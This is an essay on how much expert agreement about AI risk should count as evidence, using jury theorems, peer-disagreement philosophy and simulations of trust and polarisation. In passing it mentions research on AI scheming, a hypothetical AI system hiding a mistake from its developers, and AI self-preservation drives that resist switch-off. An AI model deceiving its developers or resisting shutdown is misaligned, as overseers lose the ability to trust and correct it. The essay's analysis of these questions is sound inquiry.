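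Real groups are rarely unanimous, but this makes little difference. The formula for split votes depends only on the margin between the two sides, so a vote of seven to three has the same likelihood ratio as a vote of four to none, about 3.6. A vote of 70 to 30 is practically as good as a unanimous one. A vote of 55 to 45 is also that strong under the formula, but judges with a skill of 0.7 would hardly ever split so evenly. Anyone who saw that result should suspect that the judges' skill was much lower.

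### Easy problems and difficult problems

Dietrich and List assume that judges usually read the evidence correctly, whatever it is. But people can share a theory or a prejudice that leads most of them to misread it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows for this. They hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter, including evidence, background theories and even the weather, and call all of this the *problem* the group faces. Given the problem, the voters are independent. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to get it right than wrong, and difficult if each is more likely to get it wrong.

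Suppose that half of all problems are easy, and that each voter is right 99% of the time on those and 49% of the time on the rest. A voter chosen at random is then right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group is right less often. The majority is almost always right on the easy problems. On the difficult ones, each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so by the law of large numbers the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Overall, the majority is right about 71% of the time with 101 voters and about 51% with 10,001, and the figure falls towards 50% as more voters are added.

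Dietrich and Spiekermann rule out such cases by assuming that problems on which voters are right 60% of the time are at least as common as problems on which they are right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50%. The example breaks this rule because problems at 49% are common and there are none at 51%. When the rule holds, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As groups grow, their reliability approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that voters are right exactly 50% of the time. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are hard, the limit is 0.8.

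This limit can be lower than the reliability ceiling. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, but a shared assumption leads most people to misread it in one case in ten, whether or not it points the right way. The majority of a very large group will then be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people are more likely to be right than wrong and that their judgments are independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that you cannot have both at once. Experts may well be right about most questions in their field, but across those questions their judgments are not independent, because the evidence is better for some questions than for others and its quality affects all the experts together. You can make their judgments independent by considering only questions with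 one particular body of evidence, but then you can no longer assume that the experts are usually right, because that evidence may be misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter gives the example of a trial in which nearly all the jurors will be wrong, even though they are right in most trials, because the innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording.

In theory, people who are usually wrong can be right more often by reversing their verdicts. That might help someone with a long record of failure, but not the jurors in the camera case, who have been right in most trials and cannot tell that this one is different.

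We can infer only a limited amount about AI risk from researchers' general competence. Their success with thousands of questions about AI systems is a reason to expect them to be right about the next ordinary one. But whether AI poses a serious risk is a single question, and they all judge it from the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead all of them, however competent they are on other questions.

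### What endorsers share

The people who worry about AI risk share much more than Carlsmith's six steps. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical article about the field, traces modern AI alignment research to Yudkowsky, and reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with their decision to join. Bostrom popularised one of the field's standard thought experiments in a 2003 paper, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips pursues it at the expense of everything people value. Many researchers discuss their work on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the AI Alignment Forum, which admits members only after existing members have come to trust them. They also tend to have the same funders and friends. (The largest funder in the article, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's own main funder, and under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it published Carlsmith's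 report.)

These ideas also reach people who have never met. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four channels that have spread them: online community-building through career advice and forums, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. A student in one country and an engineer in another could both come to endorse the ideas through the same reading list, much as the economists relied on the same banking figures.

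The common causes affect a group's reliability in different ways. Books, experiments and thought experiments contain the reasons that people judge, so their quality sets the ceiling on reliability. A background assumption, such as the idea that advanced AI will be an agent with long-term goals, can lower a group's reliability below that ceiling by making everyone misread those reasons. Friendships and funding can do the same if they make it awkward to reach the opposite verdict. Transformer raises concerns about groupthink for this reason, though evidence that researchers have close social ties is not evidence that the ties have changed their minds.

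Discussion on forums can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation makes people's opinions more alike but usually improves each person's judgement, because they learn what others know. Discussion can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade, in which people adopt an opinion because others have. Isolating researchers would prevent a cascade, but as long as they all read the same books, their agreement would still be no more reliable than the evidence in those books.

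### How high the ceiling might be

The ceiling on a crowd's reliability can differ depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose the evidence points the right way with probability q₁ if AI poses a serious risk and q₀ if it doesn't. When a very large group accepts the claim, the likelihood ratio approaches q₁/(1 − q₀). If both probabilities are 0.8, the ratio is 4. Raising q₁ to 1 increases the ratio only to 5, but raising q₀ to 0.96 increases it to 20. So the most useful thing to know about the shared argument is how likely it would be to look this convincing if AI were not very dangerous.

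Some of the argument would probably look much the same whether or not AI was dangerous. Bostrom could have written about paperclips in 2003 even if the systems of the 2020s turned out to be safe. A defender could fairly reply that sound reasoning does not need later events to confirm it, and that power was useful for almost any goal in 2003 and still is. But the thought experiment cannot show whether real systems will have goals of that sort, and the size of the risk depends heavily on whether they do.

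Experiments can do better because their results depend on how AI systems behave. But a collection of alarming examples is weaker evidence than it seems if researchers have tested many systems and remember the failures. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on scheming, meaning AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, with the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes 50 years ago. They worry that people already concerned about AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as a sign that AI has gone rogue. To the extent that this happens, alarming papers would appear even if the systems were safe, which lowers q₀.

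There is also pressure in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If companies hold back worrying results, the public evidence could look reassuring even in a dangerous world, which lowers q₁. The worrying results they do publish would then be stronger evidence, because those results had to meet a stricter standard.

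Nobody can work out the ceiling from a track record, because that would take many similar arguments with known outcomes. A reader who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.99, whichever state is true, should use the average, 0.795, which gives a limiting ratio of about 3.9. She can't learn which figure is right from the number of endorsers. Near-unanimity is a sign that the evidence is easy to read, but misleading evidence can also be very easy to read, as the hair at the crime scene was.

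### The same ceiling for sceptics

Sceptics also share reasons, so the same limit applies to them. With the illustrative figures of 0.8 and 0.7, if ten people all reject the claim, its odds should fall by a factor of 4, which takes a reader who began at 10% down to about 2.7%. If she wrongly treated the ten as independent, when the same objection had convinced them all, she would fall to 0.08%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions tended to fall into two groups. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. About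 35% of all respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. If that belief leads most of the sceptics in the sample to their conclusion, their number matters much less than whether the belief is true.

The survey does not show where the bundles came from. The beliefs support each other, so someone who works out for herself that AI is a tool might reasonably infer that she can switch it off. The sample is also small. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

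Many sceptics have other influences in common. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment research as very fringe. Another researcher compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An academic who absorbed that attitude from colleagues is no more independent of them than one regular LessWrong reader is of another.

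Some sceptics haven't judged the shared argument at all. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal) or knew it only by name. The sceptics among them must base their doubts mainly on other things, such as their experience of building AI systems. That experience is evidence too, but it is limited, because it may be a good guide to today's systems and a poor guide to far more capable ones.

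Comparing the two camps by size would therefore be a mistake. Suppose that endorsers have one body of evidence and sceptics another, that each has a reliability ceiling of 0.8, and that the two are independent given the truth. Once both camps are large, the endorsers' agreement multiplies the odds by 4 and the sceptics' agreement divides them by 4. The reader ends up with the odds she started with, whether there are 100 endorsers and 900 sceptics or the reverse. She would learn more by comparing the two bodies of evidence.

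### Strong evidence that everyone shares

Someone who endorses the shared argument could object that none of this shows it is weak. Nearly everything scientists agree about rests on evidence they share, and nobody doubts a well-checked result just because all the experts have read the same papers.

The objection is correct. The theorem limits the crowd's reliability, but that limit can be very high. If the evidence pointed the right way 99% of the time, agreement among ten judges with a skill of 0.7 that the claim is true would have a likelihood ratio of about 97, and would raise a reader's probability for the claim from 10% to about 92%. That is close to the 94% she reached by wrongly treating the judges as independent, but this time the evidence justifies it. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on reliable problem-solving, proves that correlation from common causes only slows a majority's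 convergence on the truth, as long as those causes never make its members more likely to be wrong than right.

But the endorser then has to show that the evidence is strong, and she cannot do that by citing the size of the crowd. A hundred people might accept an argument with a ceiling of 0.99 or one with a ceiling of 0.8, and their number would not reveal which. She would have to explain why this evidence would be unlikely to look so alarming if AI were safe, and for that she has to return to the content of the argument.

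Some steps in the argument for AI risk are easier to check than others. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat the experiments in which training produced unintended goals, so agreement on that claim can be strong evidence. On whether people will correct a growing problem in time, agreement among thousands of people is only slightly stronger evidence than the few historical comparisons they all draw on.

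Unlike more judges of the old evidence, new evidence can raise the limit on how reliable a group can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Each doctor adds information, so Condorcet's optimism about large groups might seem justified, but something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable at once. Experiments on AI systems have a similar weakness. A hundred laboratories can learn a great deal by testing a hundred different models for dangerous behaviour, but they all have to assume that more powerful systems will behave in similar ways, and an error in that assumption would affect all their conclusions about those systems.

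## What agreement adds after you have judged the argument yourself

Someone who has worked through the argument for AI risk is better placed than an outsider who has heard only other people's verdicts, because she also has her own. If she has judged the argument perfectly, she learns nothing more from other people's acceptance of it, as Yudkowsky argued. But she may have misjudged it, and their verdicts can help her find out.

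### The reader as one more judge

Dietrich and List's model of a jury can include her, with little change, as one more juror with her own judging skill. Suppose again that the claim begins with a probability of 10% and that the evidence points the right way 80% of the time.

As before, a perfect judge would accept 260 of 1,000 such claims, and 80 of those (31%) are true. Of the 740 the judge would reject, 20 (2.7%) are true. A reader with a judging skill of 0.7 accepts 182 of the 260 and mistakenly accepts 222 of the 740. Of the 404 claims she accepts, 62 are true, so she should put the probability that a claim she accepts is true at about 15%. A reader with a skill of 0.95 would accept 284 claims, of which 77 (27%) are true.

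The first reader has misread more than half of the arguments she accepts. She judges most arguments correctly, but nearly three-quarters of these ones do not support their conclusions, so her mistakes about them outnumber her successes with the rest. If r is the probability that the ideal reading favours the claim, then

P(serious risk) = 0.308 × r + 0.027 × (1 − r).

Before she reads anything, r is 26%. Accepting the argument raises it to 45% if her skill is 0.7, and to 87% if her skill is 0.95. Other people's verdicts can raise or lower r further, which is their only connection with AI risk in this model. The table shows what happens when other judges, each with a skill of 0.7, accept the argument without copying anyone.

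| Reader's judging skill | Chance that she was right to accept | Her probability alone | After one other judge agrees | After unlimited agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45% | 15% | 21% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Unlimited agreement raises the first reader's probability by about 15 percentage points, the second's by about 4, and the third's not at all. Judging the argument yourself therefore screens off other people's agreement completely only if your judgement is perfect, and almost completely if it is good. No reader's probability rises above 31%, because the evidence itself may be misleading.

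A reader who overestimates her own skill will settle on 31% immediately and conclude that she has nothing to learn from anyone else. She will have reached the right figure by luck if the others agree with her, and otherwise she will have ignored the people who could have corrected her.

She also can't learn from the crowd whether her starting estimate was right. A reader who started at 10% would end up at about 31% after hearing unlimited agreement, while one who started at 20% would end up at 50%. They could accept all of the crowd's verdicts and agree completely on how strong the argument is, and still differ by 19 points because they had different views of AI before they read it.

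Philosophers call evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence *higher-order evidence*, to distinguish it from evidence about the subject itself. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly gives the example of a calculation you could do in the morning, when you are wide awake, or late in the evening, when you know you make mistakes. Being tired doesn't change the correct answer, but you should be less confident in the answer you reach in the evening, even if you happened to make no mistakes. Similarly, a researcher's acceptance of Carlsmith's six steps gives a reader evidence about whether her own assessment of them is correct, but no new information about AI systems.

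### Whether a verdict replaces the reasons behind it

The calculation above uses the fact that the reader accepted the argument, but nothing from the argument itself. A stranger who knew only that someone with a skill of 0.7 had accepted it would also arrive at 15%. It seems odd that having the argument in front of her should make no difference to the reader's estimate.

Weatherson describes three ways a reader can treat her judgement and the evidence behind it. She can count them as two separate reasons, let the evidence screen off the judgement (so that the judgement adds nothing once she has the evidence), or let the judgement screen off the evidence. The calculation above uses the third option, so the six steps stop mattering once she has reached a verdict.

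Its appeal is clearest in a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A hospital doctor diagnoses a patient, prescribes a drug, and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks the doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis, even if it is correct. This is easy to explain if the doctor has only his own judgement to go on, because exhaustion makes it less reliable. It is harder to explain if he can also rely on the patient's symptoms, which support the diagnosis as strongly as before.

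One reason to reject the third option is Weatherson's regress argument, that each judgement would have to give way to a further judgement about it. He also reverses the hospital case. Helen has been on duty for 12 hours, by which time doctors in her world are usually too cautious. She thinks a drug would probably help a patient who is in some discomfort, but it would harm him if his symptoms had certain other realistic causes, which tests could rule out. If her judgement replaced the symptoms as evidence, she ought to correct for her likely overcaution and prescribe the drug without testing. Weatherson thinks this would be terrible medicine. He explains Christensen's case by the duty to avoid harm, which can require a doctor to double-check a diagnosis even when the doctor is right to believe it.

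This case is a weaker objection than the regress, because a defender of the third option could say that Helen should become a little more confident in the drug and still order the tests, since a harmful dose is much worse than a delay. Another of Weatherson's cases is a stronger objection. A man knows that he usually picks the wrong road, even after taking advice. Nine experts tell him to turn left, and he comes to agree with them. If his judgement replaced their advice, he would have only a terrible navigator's opinion and would have to doubt that left was correct, but he still has the experts' advice.

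Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, defends the second option, on which a judgement adds no evidence once you have the reasons behind it. On this view, if the shared evidence about AI risk really supports a probability of 31%, a reader who has that evidence should assign 31%, however often she misjudges other arguments.

Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's book *Normative Externalism* under the same title, argues that this goes too far. In an example from the book, Milica hears from a reliable friend that he met a mutual acquaintance at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing what others tell them. Weatherson thinks she should stay just as confident, since the drug has not made her friend any less reliable. Russell replies that she can't trust the output of a process she knows to be unreliable, even if the input is good.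 She can lose confidence for this reason without pretending that her friend never spoke.

Russell's reply seems right, but the calculation still suits someone who knows only what she concluded about an argument and how often she gets such things right. Most readers know more than that. Weatherson gives the example of a basket that contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. Someone who has made mistakes in simple sums should still believe that it contains four pieces of fruit, because she can see that it must. A few parts of the AI risk argument are nearly as easy to check. For example, a reader who has followed why the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six steps' probabilities doesn't need others to agree. Her estimate of whether people would correct a failure in time is much closer to a guess. She has little besides her own verdict to go on for that estimate, and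 a skill of 0.7 may overstate how reliable she is.

### How much weight other judges deserve

Philosophers have mostly discussed what to do when a *peer*, meaning someone about as good as you at judging the question, disagrees with you. Their answers apply to agreement too.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*. On this view, when you learn another person's verdict, you should set aside your own reasoning about the question and adopt the probability the claim would have, given that the two of you had reached these verdicts in these circumstances. The reader-as-judge calculation applies Elga's view, because a reader could have worked out the table's figures of 15% and 21% before opening Carlsmith's report.

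Despite its name, the view doesn't in general tell people to average their probabilities. Two readers who had each reached 15% would learn nothing from each other by averaging, whereas in the model their agreement takes them both to 21%. (Stating the view precisely is harder than it looks. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) show that the versions that first come to mind are untenable in Bayesian terms.)

Elga's main argument for the view is about two friends who watch a long series of horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the results. Suppose one of them always thought she was 70% likely to be right when they disagreed. After enough races she would be almost certain that she was the better judge, although she had only compared her friend's opinions with her own. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if she really is the better judge.

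On this view, if 99 peers have judged a question independently, your own careful assessment should count for very little, a consequence many people dislike. Elga accepts it, and points out that if 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer to a sum, and you get a different one, you should become extremely confident in theirs. Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because anyone who reads the problem correctly gets the true answer. Elga also sets aside, in a note, how independently the peers reached their conclusions.

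Kelly objects that Elga's equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. He imagines two people whose shared evidence warrants a probability of 30% for some claim. They both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and then split the difference at 80%. As Kelly interprets the view, 80% is now the reasonable opinion for them to hold, although neither has given the other a good reason for it. In the same way, two friends who got carried away by the same report on AI could make their confidence reasonable just by averaging their estimates.

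Elga's own method gives their opinion less weight than averaging does, because it accounts for how often people like them get carried away. But it gives the same result whether the report is excellent or worthless, as long as the same people accept it, which is Kelly's objection.

On Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the facts about who concluded what from it. How much weight each deserves varies from case to case. If a friend divides a restaurant bill and says each person owes more than the whole bill, the arithmetic outweighs her opinion almost completely. In another of Kelly's examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time so that they don't influence one another. They all declare it unsound. She should lose confidence, even though they are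 all wrong, because she can't be certain that the mistake isn't hers.

Kelly thinks that as the number of independent judges grows, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, until the evidence hardly matters. He therefore accepts that if many generally reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, it would typically be reasonable for all of them to believe its conclusion once they learned that the others had reached it too.

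However many people endorse the argument, their agreement could at most convince a reader that a perfect judge would accept it, and it could do so even if they were all mistaken about that. A reader convinced of this would still put the probability that AI is dangerous at 31%, whereas a correctly checked proof in mathematics leaves almost no doubt about the theorem.

Kelly himself warns that the number of people who agree means little unless they formed their views independently. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the world, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A student who simply follows her teacher adds no evidence beyond the teacher's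 opinion, although she may well be more reliable than if she had made up her own mind.

A third position gives other people's verdicts no weight. In an earlier paper, Kelly (2006) argued that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, who is being reasonable typically depends on who has evaluated it correctly. This is the *correct-response view*, which Elga calls the right-reasons view. Kelly's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has long divided philosophers over whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted their choice. He imagines a world with exactly the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to favour one box. A student there who has mastered all the arguments should, he thought, reach the same conclusion as she would here. On this view, a reader who has thoroughly studied the AI risk argument learns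 nothing from finding that everyone accepts it.

The example works partly because Kelly stipulates that the unanimity is a fluke. A student who knew that would be right to ignore the agreement, but one who knew only that everyone favoured one box would have some reason to suspect that the case for two was weaker than it looked to her. Kelly later changed his mind, and his total evidence view gives other people's verdicts some weight even when you have judged the evidence correctly.

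Titelbaum is among those who have continued to defend the position. *Rationality's Fixed Point* starts from the widely held principle that it is irrational to have a belief while also thinking that rationality forbids it. If your situation requires a certain belief, but misleading testimony makes it reasonable to think the belief is forbidden, you face a dilemma. Giving up the belief means lacking something that rationality requires, and keeping it breaks the principle. Titelbaum concludes that testimony can never make it reasonable to think a required belief is forbidden. On this view, if a reader's evidence requires her to think that catastrophe is unlikely, no number of endorsers could make it rational for her to conclude that this belief is forbidden.

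But this argument is about what your whole situation requires, and your situation includes what you have heard from other people. To show that their verdicts never matter, Titelbaum has to extend the result to what the argument you judged would require by itself, which he says is harder to establish. The view also assumes that the evidence has a single correct reading, and Kelly doubts that it always does. If one person gives a claim a 70% probability and another slightly less, he thinks both may be perfectly reasonable. The problem is greater with AI risk because people start from such different probabilities.

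The next table shows what the three views imply for the reader with a skill of 0.7 who has accepted the argument. It has separate entries for when she was right to accept it and when she misread it. Kelly gives no formula, so the entries for his view are a rough translation.

| View | She was right: alone | She was right: huge crowd agrees | She misread it: alone | She misread it: huge crowd agrees |
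|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 15% | 31% | 15% | 31% |
| Total evidence | Between 15% and 31% | About 31% | Between 3% and 15% | About 31% |
| Correct response | 31% | 31% | 3% | 3% |

The views differ most about the last column, where a large crowd has made the same mistake as the reader. A supporter of the correct-response view can say that the reader ought to be at 3%, which is true in the sense that the evidence supports 3%. But she can't act on this, because most readers will believe they judged the argument correctly whether or not they did, and advice to respond correctly doesn't help them tell which group they are in.

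The total evidence view is the most plausible of the three for the AI risk argument. It can explain why a reader should ignore the crowd about a calculation she has checked but listen to it about whether she has overlooked a flaw in step 4. It is vague about the cases in between, where the equal weight view at least gives a number. But the equal weight view has its own problem, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, because many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who believes it has to become less confident in it.

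### When a capable judge rejects the argument

Disagreement lowers r in the same way that agreement raises it. If the reader with a skill of 0.7 has accepted the argument and reached 15%, and then learns that an equally skilled judge rejects it, the two verdicts cancel and she returns to her original 10%. If the other judge has a skill of 0.95, she falls to about 4%, because she now has good reason to think that she misread the argument and that the ideal reading goes against the claim. A dissenter with a skill of 0.7 moves a reader with a skill of 0.95 less, from 27% to 23.5%, and would not move a perfect judge at all.

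When an equally good judge disagrees with her, she returns to 10%, not to 50%. Elga's racegoers should think each horse equally likely to have won, but only because neither horse was the favourite. Suppose half of a large group of equally skilled researchers accepted the AI risk argument and half rejected it. In the model, a reader who hadn't judged the argument herself should keep the probability she started with rather than move to 50%.

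Before she hears the other judge's verdict, the reader with a skill of 0.7 should expect a 48% chance of agreement, which would raise her estimate to 21%, and a 52% chance of disagreement, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average of these is the 15% she already has, so she can count agreement as evidence for the risk only if she would also count disagreement as evidence against it. Someone who feels confirmed by every endorser and decides that every sceptic must be a poor judge can become more confident but never less.

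Some dissent deserves to count for less. Elga discusses two friends who work out each person's share of a modest dinner bill, one getting $28 and the other $280. The first can reasonably think the second made the mistake, because even before doing the sum she would have expected an answer she found insane to be wrong. She loses this advantage if her friend finds $28 equally insane and each of them has been right in about half of such disputes. Few disagreements about AI risk are as lopsided as the one over the bill, since endorsers and sceptics each include people who find the other side's position bizarre.

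It helps to know why someone disagrees. A critic who rejects the argument because machines cannot hate people has judged a different argument, since none of Carlsmith's six steps mentions hatred. His verdict is almost no evidence about whether the reader has understood the six steps. Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power does not make a permanent seizure of it probable, which is a specific gap the reader can look for in the reasoning. In his 2019 book, Weatherson recommends pooling people's reasons in this way instead of their verdicts. Russell rejects much of the book but agrees that the right response to a disagreement depends on what best explains it.

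After she has examined Thorstad's objection, his rejection of the argument should matter less to her. It should still matter a little, because if she finds the objection unconvincing, she may have misjudged it, just as she may have misjudged the argument.

Elga expects people to discount the opinions of many who disagree with them on controversial subjects. Two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion will usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds for thinking the other is a poor judge of them. Similarly, an endorser of the argument for AI risk who thinks it obvious that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own could easily count only people who share that opinion as peers, and then find that nearly all her peers accept the argument.

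## How agreement changes your estimate of other people's judgement

The calculations so far treated each person's skill at judging arguments as known. But when a colleague accepts the argument for AI risk, you seldom know how well they judge such arguments, so their verdict is evidence about their judgement as well as about the argument. If you are already nearly sure that the argument is good, you learn mostly about their judgement.

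### Updating on the argument and the colleague together

Suppose the colleague is equally likely to be skilled or no better than chance. If he is skilled, his verdict matches the ideal reading 90% of the time. If he is at chance, he accepts half of all arguments, good or bad. (A good argument here means one whose ideal reading favours its conclusion. It can still be misleading, so none of these percentages is the probability that AI is dangerous.)

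If a reader is 50% sure that the argument is good, then in 1,000 cases like hers the colleague would accept 350 good arguments and 150 bad ones, so his acceptance raises her confidence to 70%. Skilled colleagues account for 250 of those 500 acceptances, so her estimate of the probability that he is skilled stays at 50%. She can't judge his skill from his verdict because she thought the argument was equally likely to be good or bad.

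Suppose a reader is already 99% sure that an argument is good. In 10,000 cases like hers, the colleague would accept 6,930 good arguments and 30 bad ones, so his agreement raises her confidence to about 99.6%. Skilled colleagues account for 4,460 of these 6,960 acceptances, so the chance that he is skilled rises from 50% to about 64%.

His acceptance is equally strong evidence for the argument in both cases. On average, he accepts 70% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3. His acceptance raises the first reader's odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, and the second reader's from 99 to 1 to 231 to 1. The second reader's probability rises by only about half a percentage point because it was already 99%.

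| Reader's confidence in the argument | If he accepts: argument good | If he accepts: he is skilled | If he rejects: argument good | If he rejects: he is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 26% | 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 64% | 97.7% | 18% |

The top row is for a sceptic. When a colleague accepts the argument, she and the confident reader can revise their opinions of his judgement in opposite directions, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

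This result depends mostly on the confident reader's 99%, which may not be justified. In the earlier example, a reader with a judging skill of 0.7 who had accepted the argument had only a 45% chance of being right. At 45%, a colleague's agreement raises her confidence in the argument to 66% but lowers her estimate of the chance that he is skilled to 48%. She should think very slightly less of his judgement for agreeing with her, because before he spoke the argument was more likely to be bad than good.

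### Trust that carries over to other questions

A teacher who marks an exam already knows the correct answers, so she learns only about her pupils from what they write. If a pupil with high marks then reports the result of an experiment that she did not see, his marks are a good reason to believe him.

The confident reader can do the same. Suppose her colleague has tested an unreleased AI system and says that it hid a mistake from its developers, which she would otherwise have thought 50% likely. Before she knew his view of the argument, she would have raised her estimate to 70% on his word. Now that she knows he agrees with her, she raises it to 76%. If he had agreed with her about five unrelated arguments, each of which she was 99% sure of, she would raise it to 88%. This isn't circular, because he has evidence about the tests that she lacks. But it assumes that people who judge arguments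 well also read test results well, and the more she doubts that, the less his agreement should add to her trust in his report.

People seem to transfer trust like this without prompting. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after learning what each speaker had said. In one example, either a nurse or a drug addict recommended drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people found a similar rise but no clear fall.

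In a final experiment with 416 people, the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants read an expected or an unexpected claim, then a neutral claim from the same speaker, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, though neither group differed clearly from people who had read no first claim. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though the unexpected claims only sounded unlikely and nobody had shown them to be wrong.

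### Counting one judgement twice

The trouble starts when the reader uses her improved opinion of the colleague to make his original verdict count for more.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the argument is good and asks twenty colleagues, each equally likely to be a skilled judge or to be guessing. Ten accept it and ten reject it. The verdicts cancel out, so she should stay at 80%. She can still think better of the judgement of those who agreed with her, because each of them now has about a 55% chance of being skilled, compared with about 26% for each of those who rejected the argument.

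But suppose she first estimates how skilled each colleague is, using her own verdict, which she holds with 80% confidence. She gives each colleague who agrees with her a 60% chance of being skilled and each one who disagrees a 34% chance. She then weights their verdicts by these estimates. Each acceptance multiplies her odds by 2.83, while each rejection divides them by only 1.75, so the evenly split group takes her from 80% to 99.8%. Her colleagues have given her no reason to become more confident. Her confidence rises because she counts her own verdict once as her starting confidence and again in every estimate of a colleague's skill.

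Few people would count the same agreement twice if they wrote out their reasoning. But someone who says that everyone whose judgement she respects takes AI risk seriously should ask how she came to respect them. If some of them earned her respect by taking AI risk seriously, she is using their agreement both as evidence of their good judgement and as evidence of the risk.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, find a similar fault in models of one source that makes repeated reports about one claim. Each report depends on both whether the claim is true and how reliable the source is, so hearing it makes the listener's estimates of the two dependent on each other. A listener who puts all the reports into a single calculation accounts for this dependence and gets the same answer in any order. If she revises her trust after each report and uses the new figure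 for the next one, ignoring the dependence, she gives some reports too much weight and others too little, depending on how well they fit what she already believed. Her conclusion then depends on the order of the reports.

The single calculation also has a drawback, because real listeners would have to remember every report and start again whenever a new one arrived. Merdes and colleagues also point out that the listener's initial trust keeps affecting her conclusions, however many reports she hears. So she needs a way to get a sound initial estimate.

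### What happens in a community that grades by agreement

Erik Olsson and his collaborators built a computer program called Laputa to simulate groups of people who investigate a yes-or-no question and talk to each other. Each simulated inquirer assigns a probability to the disputed claim and spreads probability over how reliable each source might be, from always right to always wrong (Angere, Olsson and Genot 2016, *Inquiry and Deliberation in Judicial Systems*). A message that fits the inquirer's current belief raises its estimate of the source's reliability. The program records only whether a message is for or against the claim, not the reasoning in it.

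Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization*, found that inquirers who began with similar leanings became more extreme in the same direction as they came to trust each other more. The same could happen in a reading group whose members all start out mildly worried about AI, and they would feel they were discovering how good each other's judgement was.

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) tested how much of this comes from revising trust. It compared Olsson's kind of inquirer, which revises its trust in sources, with a simpler kind that always assumed a source was right 66% of the time. Some of each kind communicated and some only received evidence from the world. The communities had 30, 60 or 90 members and ran for 50 rounds. Revising trust made little difference to accuracy, but it made communities more likely to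 polarise. A community counted as polarised if it ended up with at least one member more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Communication also increased polarisation, and the two together increased it by more than the sum of their separate effects. This combined effect was greater in larger networks.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports similar simulations, in which communicating inquirers who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than those with fixed trust. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the inquirers with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the trust-revising communities had split into opposed groups and stayed split.

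Part of the reason is that an inquirer in Laputa can conclude that a source is usually wrong, and then treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. People sometimes do this too. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker made participants believe it less than before. An endorser who reacted this way to sceptics would become more worried about AI each time one offered reassurance.

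Olsson's *Why Bayesian agents polarize* attributes polarisation to the combination of judging sources by whether they say what you expect and allowing that they may be systematically biased. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hahn and colleagues also found polarisation among inquirers whose trust was fixed, as long as they communicated.

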